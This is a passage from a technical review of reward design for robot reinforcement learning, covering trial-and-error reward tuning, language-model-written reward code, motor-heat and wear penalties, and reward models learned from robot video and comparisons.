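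A bonus can therefore also make a robot too cautious. The baseline reward in *PhySA* (2026), a paper on humanoid walking, gave a simulated robot 5 per step for keeping its body at a permitted height and 1.25 for each m/s of forward speed. The robot would have had to move at 4 m/s for the speed reward to match the height reward. It learned a low posture with locked knees that lasted 244 steps on average, twice as long as the more dynamic gait produced by the paper's own method, but was slower.

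### Tuning by trial and error

Engineers usually choose reward weights by training a policy, looking at the result and adjusting the weights. In an early study of this practice, *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found that 22 of 24 surveyed practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. The researchers also examined whether a reward tuned with one learning algorithm works with another.

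The test environment was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to eat as often as possible, but it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Each reward function consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents went without hunger. They then changed one training setting and ranked the functions again.

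The rankings were almost unrelated. The correlation between them (1 if identical, 0 if unrelated) was 0.07 when the discount factor changed from 0.99 to 0.8, and 0.11 when the learning rate changed. For 107 reward functions tested with four algorithms, the correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One function scored at least four times as high with a discount factor of 0.8 as with 0.99.

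Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with RL experience an hour to design a reward and choose an algorithm for this task. Under 53% of the submitted rewards, the best policy failed to do the task properly in at least one layout of the grid. Among 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted, meaning that with at least one standard algorithm, a reward they had already tried did much better than the one they submitted.

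The invalid rewards arose mainly because participants judged each state separately and forgot that rewards add up. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states looks sensible. The agent collects 0.3 on most steps there, while on a nine-step walk to the food it has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty before it arrives.

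Later work found the same problem on a humanoid robot. *FastTD3* (2025), which introduces the learning algorithm of the same name, describes training the Unitree G1 with a reward that others had tuned for PPO. With PPO the robot walked naturally, but with FastTD3 its arm movements were too abrupt to use the policy on hardware. Stronger penalties fixed this for FastTD3, but with the same penalties PPO produced a gait that was too slow to use.

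Rewards with fewer terms may transfer better. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that humanoid rewards often have more than 20 terms, but that fewer than ten were enough for robust walking with two robots and three algorithms, including PPO and FastTD3. This contrasts with the usual practice, described in *H-Zero* (2025), of tailoring a reward to each robot.

### Checking a reward without training on it

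Overfitting is hard to avoid when the only way to test a reward is to train a policy on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed comparing the reward's ranking of recorded behaviour with a person's. If the reward and the person agree on $P$ pairs of rollouts and disagree on $Q$, and there are no ties, their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

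$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{P+Q}$$

A reward that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores 0.6. In one study, 11 practitioners chose between finished rewards for the food-and-water task. They chose a reward that trained a good policy 41% more often when they saw this score.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) then had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time when the designers had seen the score and 20% when they had not. The size of this difference is very uncertain because the groups had only five and six people. The score saved little work, since designers who saw it adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. It covers only recorded behaviour, so a reward can score 1 and still favour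 behaviour that appears in no recorded rollout.

*Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control* (Yu, Wu and Ke, 2026) replaces the hand-written reward with criteria for judging whole rollouts. Pass-fail tests define success, and numerical measurements guide learning. The algorithm compares rollouts in pairs, giving priority to the pass-fail tests, and fits a score to these comparisons. It then divides each rollout's score among its steps. On a set of simulated control tasks, this method matched or outperformed hand-written rewards. The engineer no longer has to balance weights, but the policy still trains on a proxy, the fitted score.

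### Reward code written by language models

Language models can take over much of the trial and error. Eureka, a system from 2023, gives a language model the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and the model writes a batch of reward functions as short programs. Eureka trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy does best at the task. It then shows the model how each term of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch. According to the summary in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), Eureka's rewards matched or exceeded those designed by people on manipulation and walking tasks.

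*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, shows one round of a run in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The best of the policies trained on eight rewards succeeded in 89% of attempts, and the worst never succeeded. The language model then revised the best reward, which had terms for reaching, pressing and centring.

Eureka automates the guidance towards a goal, but the measure of success must be defined before it starts. It also receives only numbers as feedback, so it may not distinguish a humanoid that throws a package to its destination from one that pushes it there, since both can have the same success rate.

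*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) added a visual check. Its system, RDA, uses a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text. The VLM divides the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each with a term for every subtask. RDA trains a policy on each reward, then gives the VLM videos of the rollouts and logs of the reward terms. The VLM outputs a score from 0 to 1 for each subtask and an explanation of what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward with the highest average score, and the VLM revises the subtasks and the code. Lee and colleagues ran five rounds per task.

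In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target while maintaining contact. An early policy delivered the package by leaning its torso against it. The VLM gave the subtask of placing both hands on the package a score of 0.5 and noted that hand contact was weak. It then changed the reward for moving the package forward to

$$r_{\text{forward}} \times \min(c_{\text{left}},\, c_{\text{right}})$$

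where $c_{\text{left}}$ and $c_{\text{right}}$ measure the contact of each hand. In a weighted sum, fast pushing can make up for missing contact. In this product it cannot, because the reward is zero unless both hands touch the package. A robot could still rest both hands on the package and push with its chest, so each revision needs another look at the behaviour.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabletop tasks and four humanoid tasks. Alignment is a second vision-language model's rating of how well the videos follow the instruction, scaled from 0 to 1.

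| Reward | Tabletop alignment | Tabletop success | Humanoid alignment | Humanoid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Hand-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

On the package task, RDA's policies reached full success early, when their alignment was only 0.30. Alignment then rose to 0.68, against 0.28 for Eureka. In a separate test on two tasks, adding the visual analysis to a version of Eureka raised alignment from 0.35 to 0.82, so most of the gain comes from that analysis. The drawback is computing time, since five rounds of eight candidates each require training 40 policies for one humanoid task.

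The alignment scores favour RDA to an unknown degree. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge videos during the search and GPT-4.1 for the final ratings, and two models from the same developer may miss the same faults. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that video ratings can also be unreliable. Two of the paper's authors rated videos themselves, and their ratings of task completion correlated well with the benchmark scores for simple arm tasks (0.78) but poorly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). Success in those last two groups often depends on forces or speeds that are hard to judge by eye. A VLM judge was about as accurate as the raters on poor policies, but its average error on the best policies was almost twice theirs.

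The same comparison found policies that scored well but behaved in unwanted ways. One simulated assistive robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kg. On the humanoid walking and crawling tasks, nine learned policies also reached 75%, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop backwards or rock in place earned about as much. This shows that the benchmark's hand-written reward was at fault, regardless of the method used to find a policy.

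With equal training budgets, the published search methods performed much alike, and only four of 30 design changes clearly helped. Later search rounds mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. An attempt to save computing time by screening rewards before training also failed. The screen required each reward to score an expert's rollouts above random ones, and all of the roughly 600 candidates passed. These searches also test every candidate with the same learning algorithm, so they can overfit to that algorithm, as Booth's participants did.

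### What code can measure on a real robot

Reward code works well in simulation because it can easily read the exact velocity of the body, the position of the package and the force on each hand from the simulator's state. The formula for the package needs two contact readings, which a simulator supplies automatically but a real humanoid can provide only with suitable sensors in its hands.

Even the first term of the walking reward is hard to compute outside a simulator because, as Qian and colleagues note, a real robot cannot easily measure its linear velocity. During training, the value network received the true velocity from the simulator, while the policy received an estimate that another network computed from recent joint and motion readings. The walking speed recorded on the real A1 was also this network's estimate. A reward computed from a wrong estimate is also wrong, and a policy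 that trains on the robot can learn to exploit the error.

A policy trained only in simulation no longer needs a reward once it runs on the robot. But a reward matters if training continues on hardware, or if someone wants to check there whether the policy still does what the reward was meant to encourage. A robot arm in a real kitchen has no variable for how far the drawer is open, so its reward has to come from an added sensor, a person or a model that interprets camera images.

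## Motor heat and mechanical wear as part of the objective

Motor heat is a strain on the hardware that a robot can measure while it works, because its motors usually contain temperature sensors. The four-legged Unitree Go2 shuts down when any of its twelve motors reaches about 86 °C. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026), a Go2 using the manufacturer's controller walked at 1 m/s in a 27 °C room and shut down after about two hours, with charge left in its battery.

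Most of the heat comes from the current in the motor windings. Torque is roughly proportional to current and heat to the square of current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. By Ségas and colleagues' measurements, a hip motor gives off about 12 W at a torque of 5 N m and 49 W at 10 N m, even if the joint does not move.

### Why a sum over the joints misses the point

An engineer can compute this heat at every step and penalize the total, but a shutdown depends on the hottest motor. Suppose one robot's three joints settle at 60 °C each, while another's settle at 40, 40 and 90 °C. The second robot's temperatures have the lower sum, 170 rather than 180, so if all the motors cool equally well, it also produces less heat. The penalty therefore favours the second robot, even though its 90 °C joint makes it shut down while the first keeps running.

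In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) report this problem on a Go2 with wheels on its feet. As the robot rolled along, its legs slowly spread outward and its hip motors heated up, both with the manufacturer's controller and with a learned policy whose reward already included a torque term. The team guessed that lifting the feet occasionally would bring the hips back in, and trained a policy for flat ground that does so. The robot then covered a route of about 2.8 km without stopping because of overheating. An engineer can use this kind of fix only after identifying the movement that causes the heating.

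### Minutes of heating, seconds of training

Directly rewarding low motor temperature is difficult because temperature responds slowly to changes in heat. Ségas and colleagues estimate that an extra 10 W of heat in a motor raises its temperature by about half a degree over 20 seconds, but raises its final steady temperature by roughly 20 °C.

A simplified example is a single motor with a time constant of 20 minutes, which heats at a rate equal to the gap between its current and settling temperatures divided by 20 minutes. Starting at 25 °C, the motor warms by 1.1 °C in a 20-second rollout under a gait with a settling temperature of 90 °C, and by 0.75 °C under one with a settling temperature of 70 °C. The motor temperatures differ by only a third of a degree at the end of the rollout, although only the hotter gait eventually causes a shutdown. Longer rollouts help little because of discounting.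 With 50 decisions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the penalty for a shutdown one minute ahead is reduced to less than a trillionth of its full value.

### A limit on the rate of heating

Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *Olaf*, built a walking robot of the Disney character Olaf, whose small neck motors hold up a heavy head inside a costume. To stop them overheating, the team turned the limit on temperature into a limit on its rate of change, using a tool from control theory, the control barrier function:

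$$\dot T \le \gamma\,(T_{\max}-T)$$

Here $\dot T$ is the rate of heating, $T_{\max}$ is the highest permitted temperature and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The permitted heating rate falls as a motor approaches its temperature limit and reaches zero at the limit. Above the limit, the motor has to cool. The penalty is the amount by which the motor's heating rate exceeds the permitted rate, and it responds to torque immediately.

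Qian and colleagues applied this penalty to all twelve motors of the Unitree A1, the robot whose other reward terms appear in the previous section. Their simulator includes a thermal model in which neighbouring motors warm each other, and the policy receives the motor temperatures, which have a limit of 60 °C, as input. Temperatures hardly change during a 20-second rollout, so many rollouts began with motors near the limit or up to 10 °C above it to expose the policy to the penalty.

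The trained policy held the robot's body higher and took quicker steps. In simulation, this let the legs support the same weight with less torque. But Qian and colleagues acknowledge that the robot keeps this cautious posture even when its motors are cool, which makes slopes and stairs harder.

Ségas and colleagues object to judging a gait by how fast it heats the motor, because that rate also depends on the motor's starting temperature. In the single-motor example, the harmful gait heats the motor by 3.25 °C per minute from 25 °C, but by only 0.5 °C per minute from 80 °C. The safe gait heats a cold motor by 2.25 °C per minute, so by rate alone it looks worse than the harmful gait in a hot motor. Qian and colleagues reduce this effect by treating all temperatures below 55 °C as 55 °C when they compute the permitted rate.

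### A correction for hot motors

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, wanted the A1 to stay agile while its motors were cool. They first trained a walking policy with no temperature term and froze it. They then trained a residual policy, which receives the motor temperatures and adds a correction to the frozen policy's output:

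$$\theta_{\text{target}} = \theta_0 + a^{\text{walk}} + a^{\text{correction}}$$

where $\theta_0$ holds the default joint angles. The residual policy keeps the original walking rewards, pays a penalty for large corrections, and pays another for each motor's rate of heating. By the paper's description, the heating penalty is almost zero for a cool motor and grows exponentially from about 50 °C. The printed formula gives every motor below 60 °C the same weight, probably because of a misprint. Replacing its minimum with a maximum gives a weight of

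$$\exp\!\big(-0.35\,\max(60-T,\,0)\big)$$

which is 0.03 at 50 °C and 1 at 60 °C, as described.

Splitting the policy in two made a large difference. When Wan and colleagues added the heating penalty to a single policy and continued training on rough terrain, the robot stood still. With a residual policy trained using the same reward weights, it walked. This supports their explanation that agile and heat-saving movement are too different for one network to learn together, rather than the alternative that the penalty outweighed the reward for walking.

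The residual policy also gives up part of the task when the motors start hot. In simulated trials on stairs with a 3 kg load, it did about as well as the frozen policy when the motors started at 30 °C. When they started at 58 °C, it cut the share of trials ending in overheating from about 70% to under 10%, but the robot drifted off its planned path in about 70% of trials. Turning away from the climb keeps the motors cooler, and the reward allowed the policy to follow the path less closely in exchange for lower temperatures.

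### The temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues penalize the temperatures at which the motors would settle if the robot kept walking in the same way. They model the Go2 as a network of 13 temperatures, one for each motor and one for the body. Each motor gains heat from current, friction and its electronics, and loses heat to the air, the body and its neighbours. With all 13 temperatures in a vector $T$, the network has the form

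$$C\,\dot T = b - A\,T$$

where $C$ contains the heat capacities, $b$ the heat sources and the effect of the surrounding air, and $A$ mainly the rates at which heat flows away. Once the motors have settled, $\dot T$ is zero, so

$$A\,T_{\text{ss}} = b, \qquad T_{\text{ss}} = A^{-1}b$$

The computer fills in $A$ and $b$ from the squared torques and joint speeds, averaged over about the last second. It solves the 13 equations in microseconds, so it can do this at every step for every simulated robot. The equations don't include the heat capacities because these affect only how long the motors take to reach a steady temperature. A change in torque alters $T_{\text{ss}}$ within one gait cycle, and the policy needs no temperature input.

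This approach depends on an accurate thermal model. Ségas and colleagues fitted their model to two runs of more than four hours each on one robot. The model's average error was below 1 °C on 21 other runs, some of which used a second robot.

The reward then turns the twelve predicted motor temperatures into one number. It rescales each so that 40 °C or less becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1, and takes a power mean of the results $x_i$:

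$$r_{\text{heat}} = \left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p = 20$$

With $p=1$ the power mean is the ordinary average, and as $p$ grows it approaches the maximum. For the three joints at 60 °C, the power mean is 0.5. For the joints at 40, 40 and 90 °C it is 1.18, although their ordinary average is only 0.42. The maximum would also rank the two robots correctly, but it would respond only to the hottest joint. Penalizing the variance between joints would be worse, since a policy could reduce the variance by heating the cool joints.

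The model also takes the robot's walking speed as an input, because moving air cools the motors. Ségas and colleagues use the commanded speed instead of the measured speed "to prevent reward hacking". They do not describe the exploit, but a likely one is walking faster than commanded. In their model, a front motor loses heat to the air 1.5 times as readily at 1 m/s as at rest, so if the model used the measured speed, a policy could lower the predicted temperatures by walking faster. They report no training run with the measured speed, so it is unknown whether a policy would find this exploit.

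### What the robots gained

All three methods kept real robots walking for longer:

| Method | Robot, load and ground | Ordinary policy | Thermal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on heating rate (Qian and colleagues) | A1, 3 kg, flat | Overheated after 7 minutes | About 27 minutes, until the battery was empty |
| Residual policy (Wan and colleagues) | A1, 3 kg, mixed outdoor terrain | Overheated after about 5 minutes | Completed the 650 m route in about 13 minutes |
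| Predicted settling temperature (Ségas and colleagues) | Go2, 5 kg, flat | Overheated after 19 minutes | 174 minutes, until the battery was empty |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods, because the robots, loads and terrain differ. In the Go2 test, room temperature also differed, at 26 °C for the thermal policy and 22 °C for the ordinary one. With the thermal policy, the robot walked 10 km with its hottest motor 14 °C below the shutdown threshold, and used 142 W compared with 244 W under the ordinary policy. On a factory circuit with stairs and no load, it completed 47 laps on one battery with the thermal policy, but overheated after 25 with the ordinary one.

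A simpler penalty might have achieved much of this. Ségas and colleagues also trained a policy with a penalty on the sum of squared torques, using the largest weight that still let it learn to walk on every terrain. In simulation with a 5 kg load, the hottest motor would settle at 131 °C under the ordinary policy, 80 °C under the torque penalty and 72 °C under the new reward. They report no endurance run for the torque-penalty policy, but since 80 °C is below the shutdown threshold, it might also have run until the battery was empty, with less thermal margin. Targeting the hottest joint instead of penalizing a sum therefore lowered the temperature by about 8 °C in this test, a much smaller advantage than the increase from 19 to 174 minutes suggests.

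Predicting the settling temperature also assumes that the robot will keep walking for a long time. A cool robot with one flight of stairs to climb could safely let its motors heat quickly for a minute. This policy has no temperature input, so it limits heating even when the motors are in no danger of overheating.

### Wear during exploration

Motors cool when a robot rests, but wear is permanent, and robots seldom have a sensor for it. Training on a real robot can cause wear before there is a finished policy to evaluate, because many algorithms explore by adding new random noise to every action. Raffin (2025), in *Enabling Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, tried this kind of exploration on a humanoid's flexible neck, which four tendons pull into position. The rapidly changing commands damaged the tendons, and he stopped the experiment.

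Raffin's alternative makes the noise a function of the robot's state. The algorithm redraws the function's random parameters every few steps, so similar states receive similar noise between draws. On four simulated walking robots, redrawing every eight steps reduced the jitter in the actions by 15 to 33% compared with ordinary noise, and returns were similar. The neck then learned to reach target poses in two hours, with average errors below 3 mm and 3°. Jitter is only a proxy for wear, and Raffin did not measure how much the smoother noise extended tendon life.

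In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) built a robot that learns to play video games by moving a joystick. The plastic gears in its first motors wore out, while the metal replacements showed no wear after several weeks of continuous use. Then the joystick wore out, and the team traced this to the motors' default control settings, which made every movement jerky. They softened the settings and added a reflex that cuts a motor's torque for a millisecond when its current spikes. After that, one joystick lasted for weeks. No reward term would have fixed the jerks, because the policy chose only among 18 joystick actions, though a penalty could have made it switch between them less often.

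### Fatigue as a reward

Repeated loading can break a part even when no single load is strong enough to do so. Engineers estimate this fatigue damage with Miner's rule. If a part goes through $n_k$ load cycles of size $k$ and would fail after $N_k$ of them, its damage is

$$D = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N_k}$$

and it should fail when $D$ reaches 1. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, used this rule to train a robot arm to spare its tools. After each simulated rollout, their software divides the tool into small elements, calculates the stress in each over time, counts the load cycles and adds up the damage. Suppose one use puts an element through two cycles that it could survive 10,000 times and one that it could survive 1,000 times. The damage is 0.0012, which leaves 832 more uses. The tool's remaining life is that of its worst element, just as a shutdown depends on the hottest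 motor.

The lifespan reward counts only when the task succeeds, because a robot could otherwise preserve its tool perfectly by never touching anything. The reward is also given only at the end of the rollout, so Wu and colleagues credit earlier actions by adding it to each earlier step, multiplied by 0.95 for every step in between. In a rollout of 20 steps, the start receives about 0.36 of the final reward.

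The scale of the reward matters too. The formula $1-1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the number of uses left, barely rewards improvements to a tool that already lasts long. Doubling its life from 500 to 1,000 uses raises the reward only from 0.998 to 0.999. Wu and colleagues instead scale each lifespan against the range seen in up to 500 recent successful rollouts. In simulation, all four of their test tools lasted longer with this scaling than with the fixed formula.

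They then had a real arm use 3D-printed tools until they broke, with notches to speed up the failures. One tool lasted an average of 1,682 uses pushing a 2 kg object under the lifespan policy, compared with 844 under a policy trained only on the task. The other tool lasted an average of 824 uses opening a door, compared with 522. In the other two combinations of tool and task, the tools under the lifespan policy were still intact when the team stopped the tests at about 900 and 1,900 uses, while the task-only policy broke them after 281 and 611. Each average comes from only three trials, but counting real breakages is much stronger evidence than measuring smoothness. In simulation, a policy that minimized torque did worse than the lifespan policy because it sometimes pushed with a weak part of the tool.

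Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SATA*, use fatigue in a looser sense, borrowed from tired muscles. Their policy controls the torques of a Go2 directly and receives a fatigue value $\zeta$ for each joint:

$$\zeta_t = \big(\zeta_{t-1} + |\tau_t|\,\Delta t\big)\,\beta$$

where $\tau_t$ is the torque, $\Delta t$ is the time step and $\beta$ is a recovery factor that makes fatigue fade. A penalty multiplies fatigue by torque, so effort costs more in a joint that has been working hard. This gives the policy a per-step reason to share the load among its legs, without a thermal model or a stress simulation.

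But the fatigue value $\zeta$ matches neither heat nor metal fatigue. Heat grows with the square of torque, whereas $\zeta$ grows in proportion to torque. $\zeta$ also falls with rest, which does not undo fatigue damage in metal. In real-world tests, the robot coped with pushes, soft ground and a 1.2 km walk, but Li and colleagues report no measurements of wear. Their ablation removed the whole muscle model, so it cannot isolate the effect of $\zeta$.

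Researchers mostly rely on calculations to assess wear in a robot's own gears. *MOBIUS* (2025), a paper on a robot that walks, crawls and climbs, estimates from a standard stress formula that the robot's gears would last about 280,000 cycles at peak walking torque, or 78 hours at one such cycle per second. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) uses computed ground forces to assess wear from impacts. To make Olaf's footsteps quieter, Müller and colleagues penalized sudden changes in the vertical speed of its feet, which should also reduce gear wear.

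None of these studies compared how long gears or bearings last under different learned policies. Such a test would require running matched robots for weeks or months, then measuring the play in their joints or taking them apart. Until someone does this, the claim that a smoother or gentler policy makes a robot's joints last longer is mechanically plausible but untested.

### Working with joints that are already damaged

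A policy can also learn to cope with wear that has already happened. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) give each joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply the policy's command by it, so a joint with a health of 0.5 carries out half the command. A second network estimates these values from the last ten observations and actions, and the policy uses the estimates to rely more on the robot's healthy joints.

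A policy trained with joint damage and the health estimates opened a cabinet drawer in 72.6% of trials when up to four of the robot arm's joints were weakened. A policy trained with the same damage but without the estimates succeeded in 64.8% of trials, and an ordinary policy in 59.6%. Zhang and colleagues tested only in simulation and leave real hardware to future work.

Their reward does nothing to prevent damage. The simulator sets each joint's health regardless of how the policy uses the joint, so overloading a healthy joint to spare a weak one carries no penalty. On a real arm, that extra load would heat the healthy joint and could wear it out sooner.

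## Reward models learned from robot video and from comparisons

A reward model is a trained network that takes video of the robot and a written instruction and outputs a score, which the training algorithm uses as the reward. It can score things that a real robot has no sensor for, such as how far a kitchen drawer is open. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods of this kind that build on large pretrained models. What a reward model learns to score depends mainly on the labels in its training data.

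### Success labels, progress labels and comparisons

A success label records whether a rollout completed the task, but not how close a failed rollout came. A person can give one in seconds. A model trained on such labels is called a success detector.

A progress label records how far the task has advanced. People can grade progress by eye, but researchers more often compute it from elapsed time. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$. This requires no manual labeling, but it assumes steady progress. Suppose a demonstrator spends eight seconds lining up the gripper with a drawer handle and two seconds pulling. The frame just before the pull gets 0.8, although the drawer is still shut, so a robot that lines up its gripper and then stops could earn a reward of about 0.8.

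A comparison records which of two rollouts is better. A policy needs a number to train on, and the standard way to get one from comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives rollouts A and B the scores $s_A$ and $s_B$ and predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.8, the difference is 1.2 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 0.77. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.26 if the person chose A and 1.46 if they chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores much more. If people prefer A in 77 of 100 comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by about 1.2.

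Only differences between scores affect the prediction, so adding 5 to both leaves it unchanged, but the addition can change what a policy learns. If the robot receives its score at every step, an extra 5 works like the survival bonus for walking robots, and the policy may gain by prolonging the task. Designers therefore have to choose the zero point themselves when a score is learned from comparisons.

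### RoboReward and its invented failures

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) first tested which labels produce the most useful reward. For three simulated tasks, they trained VLMs to predict success, continuous progress or progress in five levels, then trained policies using the predictions as rewards. The policies learned almost as fast from either kind of predicted progress as from the simulator's true success signal, but much more slowly from predicted success.

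The team chose the five-level version because people can apply it more consistently than a continuous scale. A rollout gets a 1 if nothing relevant to the goal has changed by the end, a 2 if there is a small but insufficient change, a 3 if it makes good progress but violates a major requirement or several requirements, a 4 if it misses one minor requirement, and a 5 if it meets every requirement.

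A model needs examples of failure to learn the lower grades, but the largest public collection of robot data, Open X-Embodiment, consists mostly of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues created failures from these videos in two ways. First, they changed the instruction paired with a video. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and complete failure if the instruction is to clean the pot. Second, they cut videos short without changing the instruction. A VLM then checked the resulting grades and discarded the doubtful ones.

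To include real failures, Lee and colleagues added rollouts from *RoboArena* (2025), a project in which people at several institutions compare robot policies on tasks they choose and score each attempt. They fine-tuned two VLMs, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the resulting training set of 45,072 graded examples.

RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 examples with human-checked grades. It measures a model's mean absolute error, the average distance between its grades and the correct ones. A model that outputs 4, 3 and 2 for rollouts that deserve 5, 3 and 1 has an error of 0.67. RoboReward-8B had an error of 0.665, compared with 0.892 for the same VLM before fine-tuning and 0.691 for GPT-5 mini, the best general-purpose model in the test. RoboReward-8B's accuracy was uneven, with an error of 1.394 on videos of one two-armed robot.

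Training on the invented failures lowered the error of the smaller model, RoboReward-4B, from 1.450 to 0.845. But on the RoboArena rollouts, where the failures are real, its error was about the same with them (0.806) as without them (0.797). Lee and colleagues conclude that RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot, covers too few situations to train a general model. This is plausible, but the rest of the benchmark contains failures made by the same method as those in the training data, so part of the gain may come from learning to recognize failures made that way.

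A more direct test is whether a robot can learn from the grades. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion policy on a real WidowX arm, using an RL method called DSRL, which learns to choose the random numbers from which the policy generates its actions. The arm had to move a toy monkey onto a towel and pull out a drawer, and the reward came only at the end of each attempt. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

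| Reward used in training | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Success judged by a person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics | 10% | 45% |

RoboReward clearly improved both policies. Its shortfall relative to a human judge is less certain, because success rates of 80% and 90% over 20 trials are 16 and 18 successes, a difference that chance could easily produce.

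Newer models make smaller errors on the benchmark. *FLORA* (Leng, Man and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of 0.400 for a reward model from Nvidia, whose improvement was mainly on partly completed tasks, and 0.554 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Astra. *D&A* (2026), which has a VLM describe a video before assessing it, reports 0.63 with GPT-6 Astra. Since how a model is questioned can change its error by almost 0.08, small differences between papers are weak evidence that one reward model is better than another.

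### Robometer and its automatic comparisons

Robot laboratories have many recordings of failed attempts that nobody has graded. Assigning progress to each frame of such a recording is hard, because the robot may advance, slip back and try again. It is easy, though, to say that the attempt as a whole was worse than a successful demonstration of the same task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, used this to train a 4-billion-parameter VLM on three losses at once:

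$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{progress}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}}$$

The progress loss compares the model's estimate for each frame with a label, which for successful demonstrations is $t/T$. The success loss trains the model to recognise the frame at which the task is complete. For the preference loss, the model receives two videos and one instruction and outputs the probability that the first video shows the instruction carried out better. It computes this probability from both videos together, not from the difference between two separate scores as in the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy's reward is the progress estimate. The comparisons affect this estimate indirectly, because all three outputs come from the same network.

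Software builds the pairs by three rules. It can take two attempts at the same task and mark the one with the better outcome as preferred. It can pair videos of different tasks, mark the one that matches the instruction as preferred, and give the other zero progress throughout. It can also play part of a successful video backwards, so the robot appears to undo its work, and mark the forward version as preferred. The reversed frames get falling progress labels. The model receives eight frames from each video, so it cannot use length as a clue to quality.

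The training set, RBM-1M, has more than a million recordings of people and of 21 types of robot. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested Robometer on scenes from three universities that appear in no training set. They measured Kendall's rank correlation, which has the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient but also counts tied pairs in the denominator. Robometer scored 0.64, which would mean that it ranked 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. RoboReward-8B scored 0.47. Part of this gap may come from RoboReward's five grades, which produce many ties and pull its score towards zero.

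Data contributed more to the gap than the training method did. The smaller RoboReward-4B scored 0.50, and Robometer trained on RoboReward's data scored 0.55. Training Robometer on the full RBM-1M raised its score to 0.64.

Training on comparisons made the model much better at ranking attempts. The rank correlation was 0.31 with the progress loss but no comparisons, 0.54 with comparisons made from successful videos, and 0.64 when failed attempts were added. Many papers report the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful videos as evidence of a good reward, but here it stayed between 0.93 and 0.95, so it barely differed between a model that ranked attempts poorly and one that ranked them well.

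Robometer's comparisons follow rules that rank success above failure, the requested task above another task, and forward above backward. None of them records a person's taste. If one rollout eases the drawer open and another yanks it, both are complete successes and no rule ranks them. The word "preference" in the name of the loss refers only to the loss's mathematical form.

In a test on a real arm, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues improved an existing vision-language-action model (VLA) with the reinforcement learning method DSRL. Robometer supplied the reward and detected when an attempt had succeeded, and a person only reset the scene. Within 45 minutes, success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% when RoboReward-4B supplied the reward. On a two-stage task, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and did not rise with RoboReward. Each figure comes from 20 trials.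 The team attributes RoboReward's weaker results to its tendency to give full marks for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, an error that a policy in training can exploit.

### Scoring with an unmodified VLM, and with three separate models

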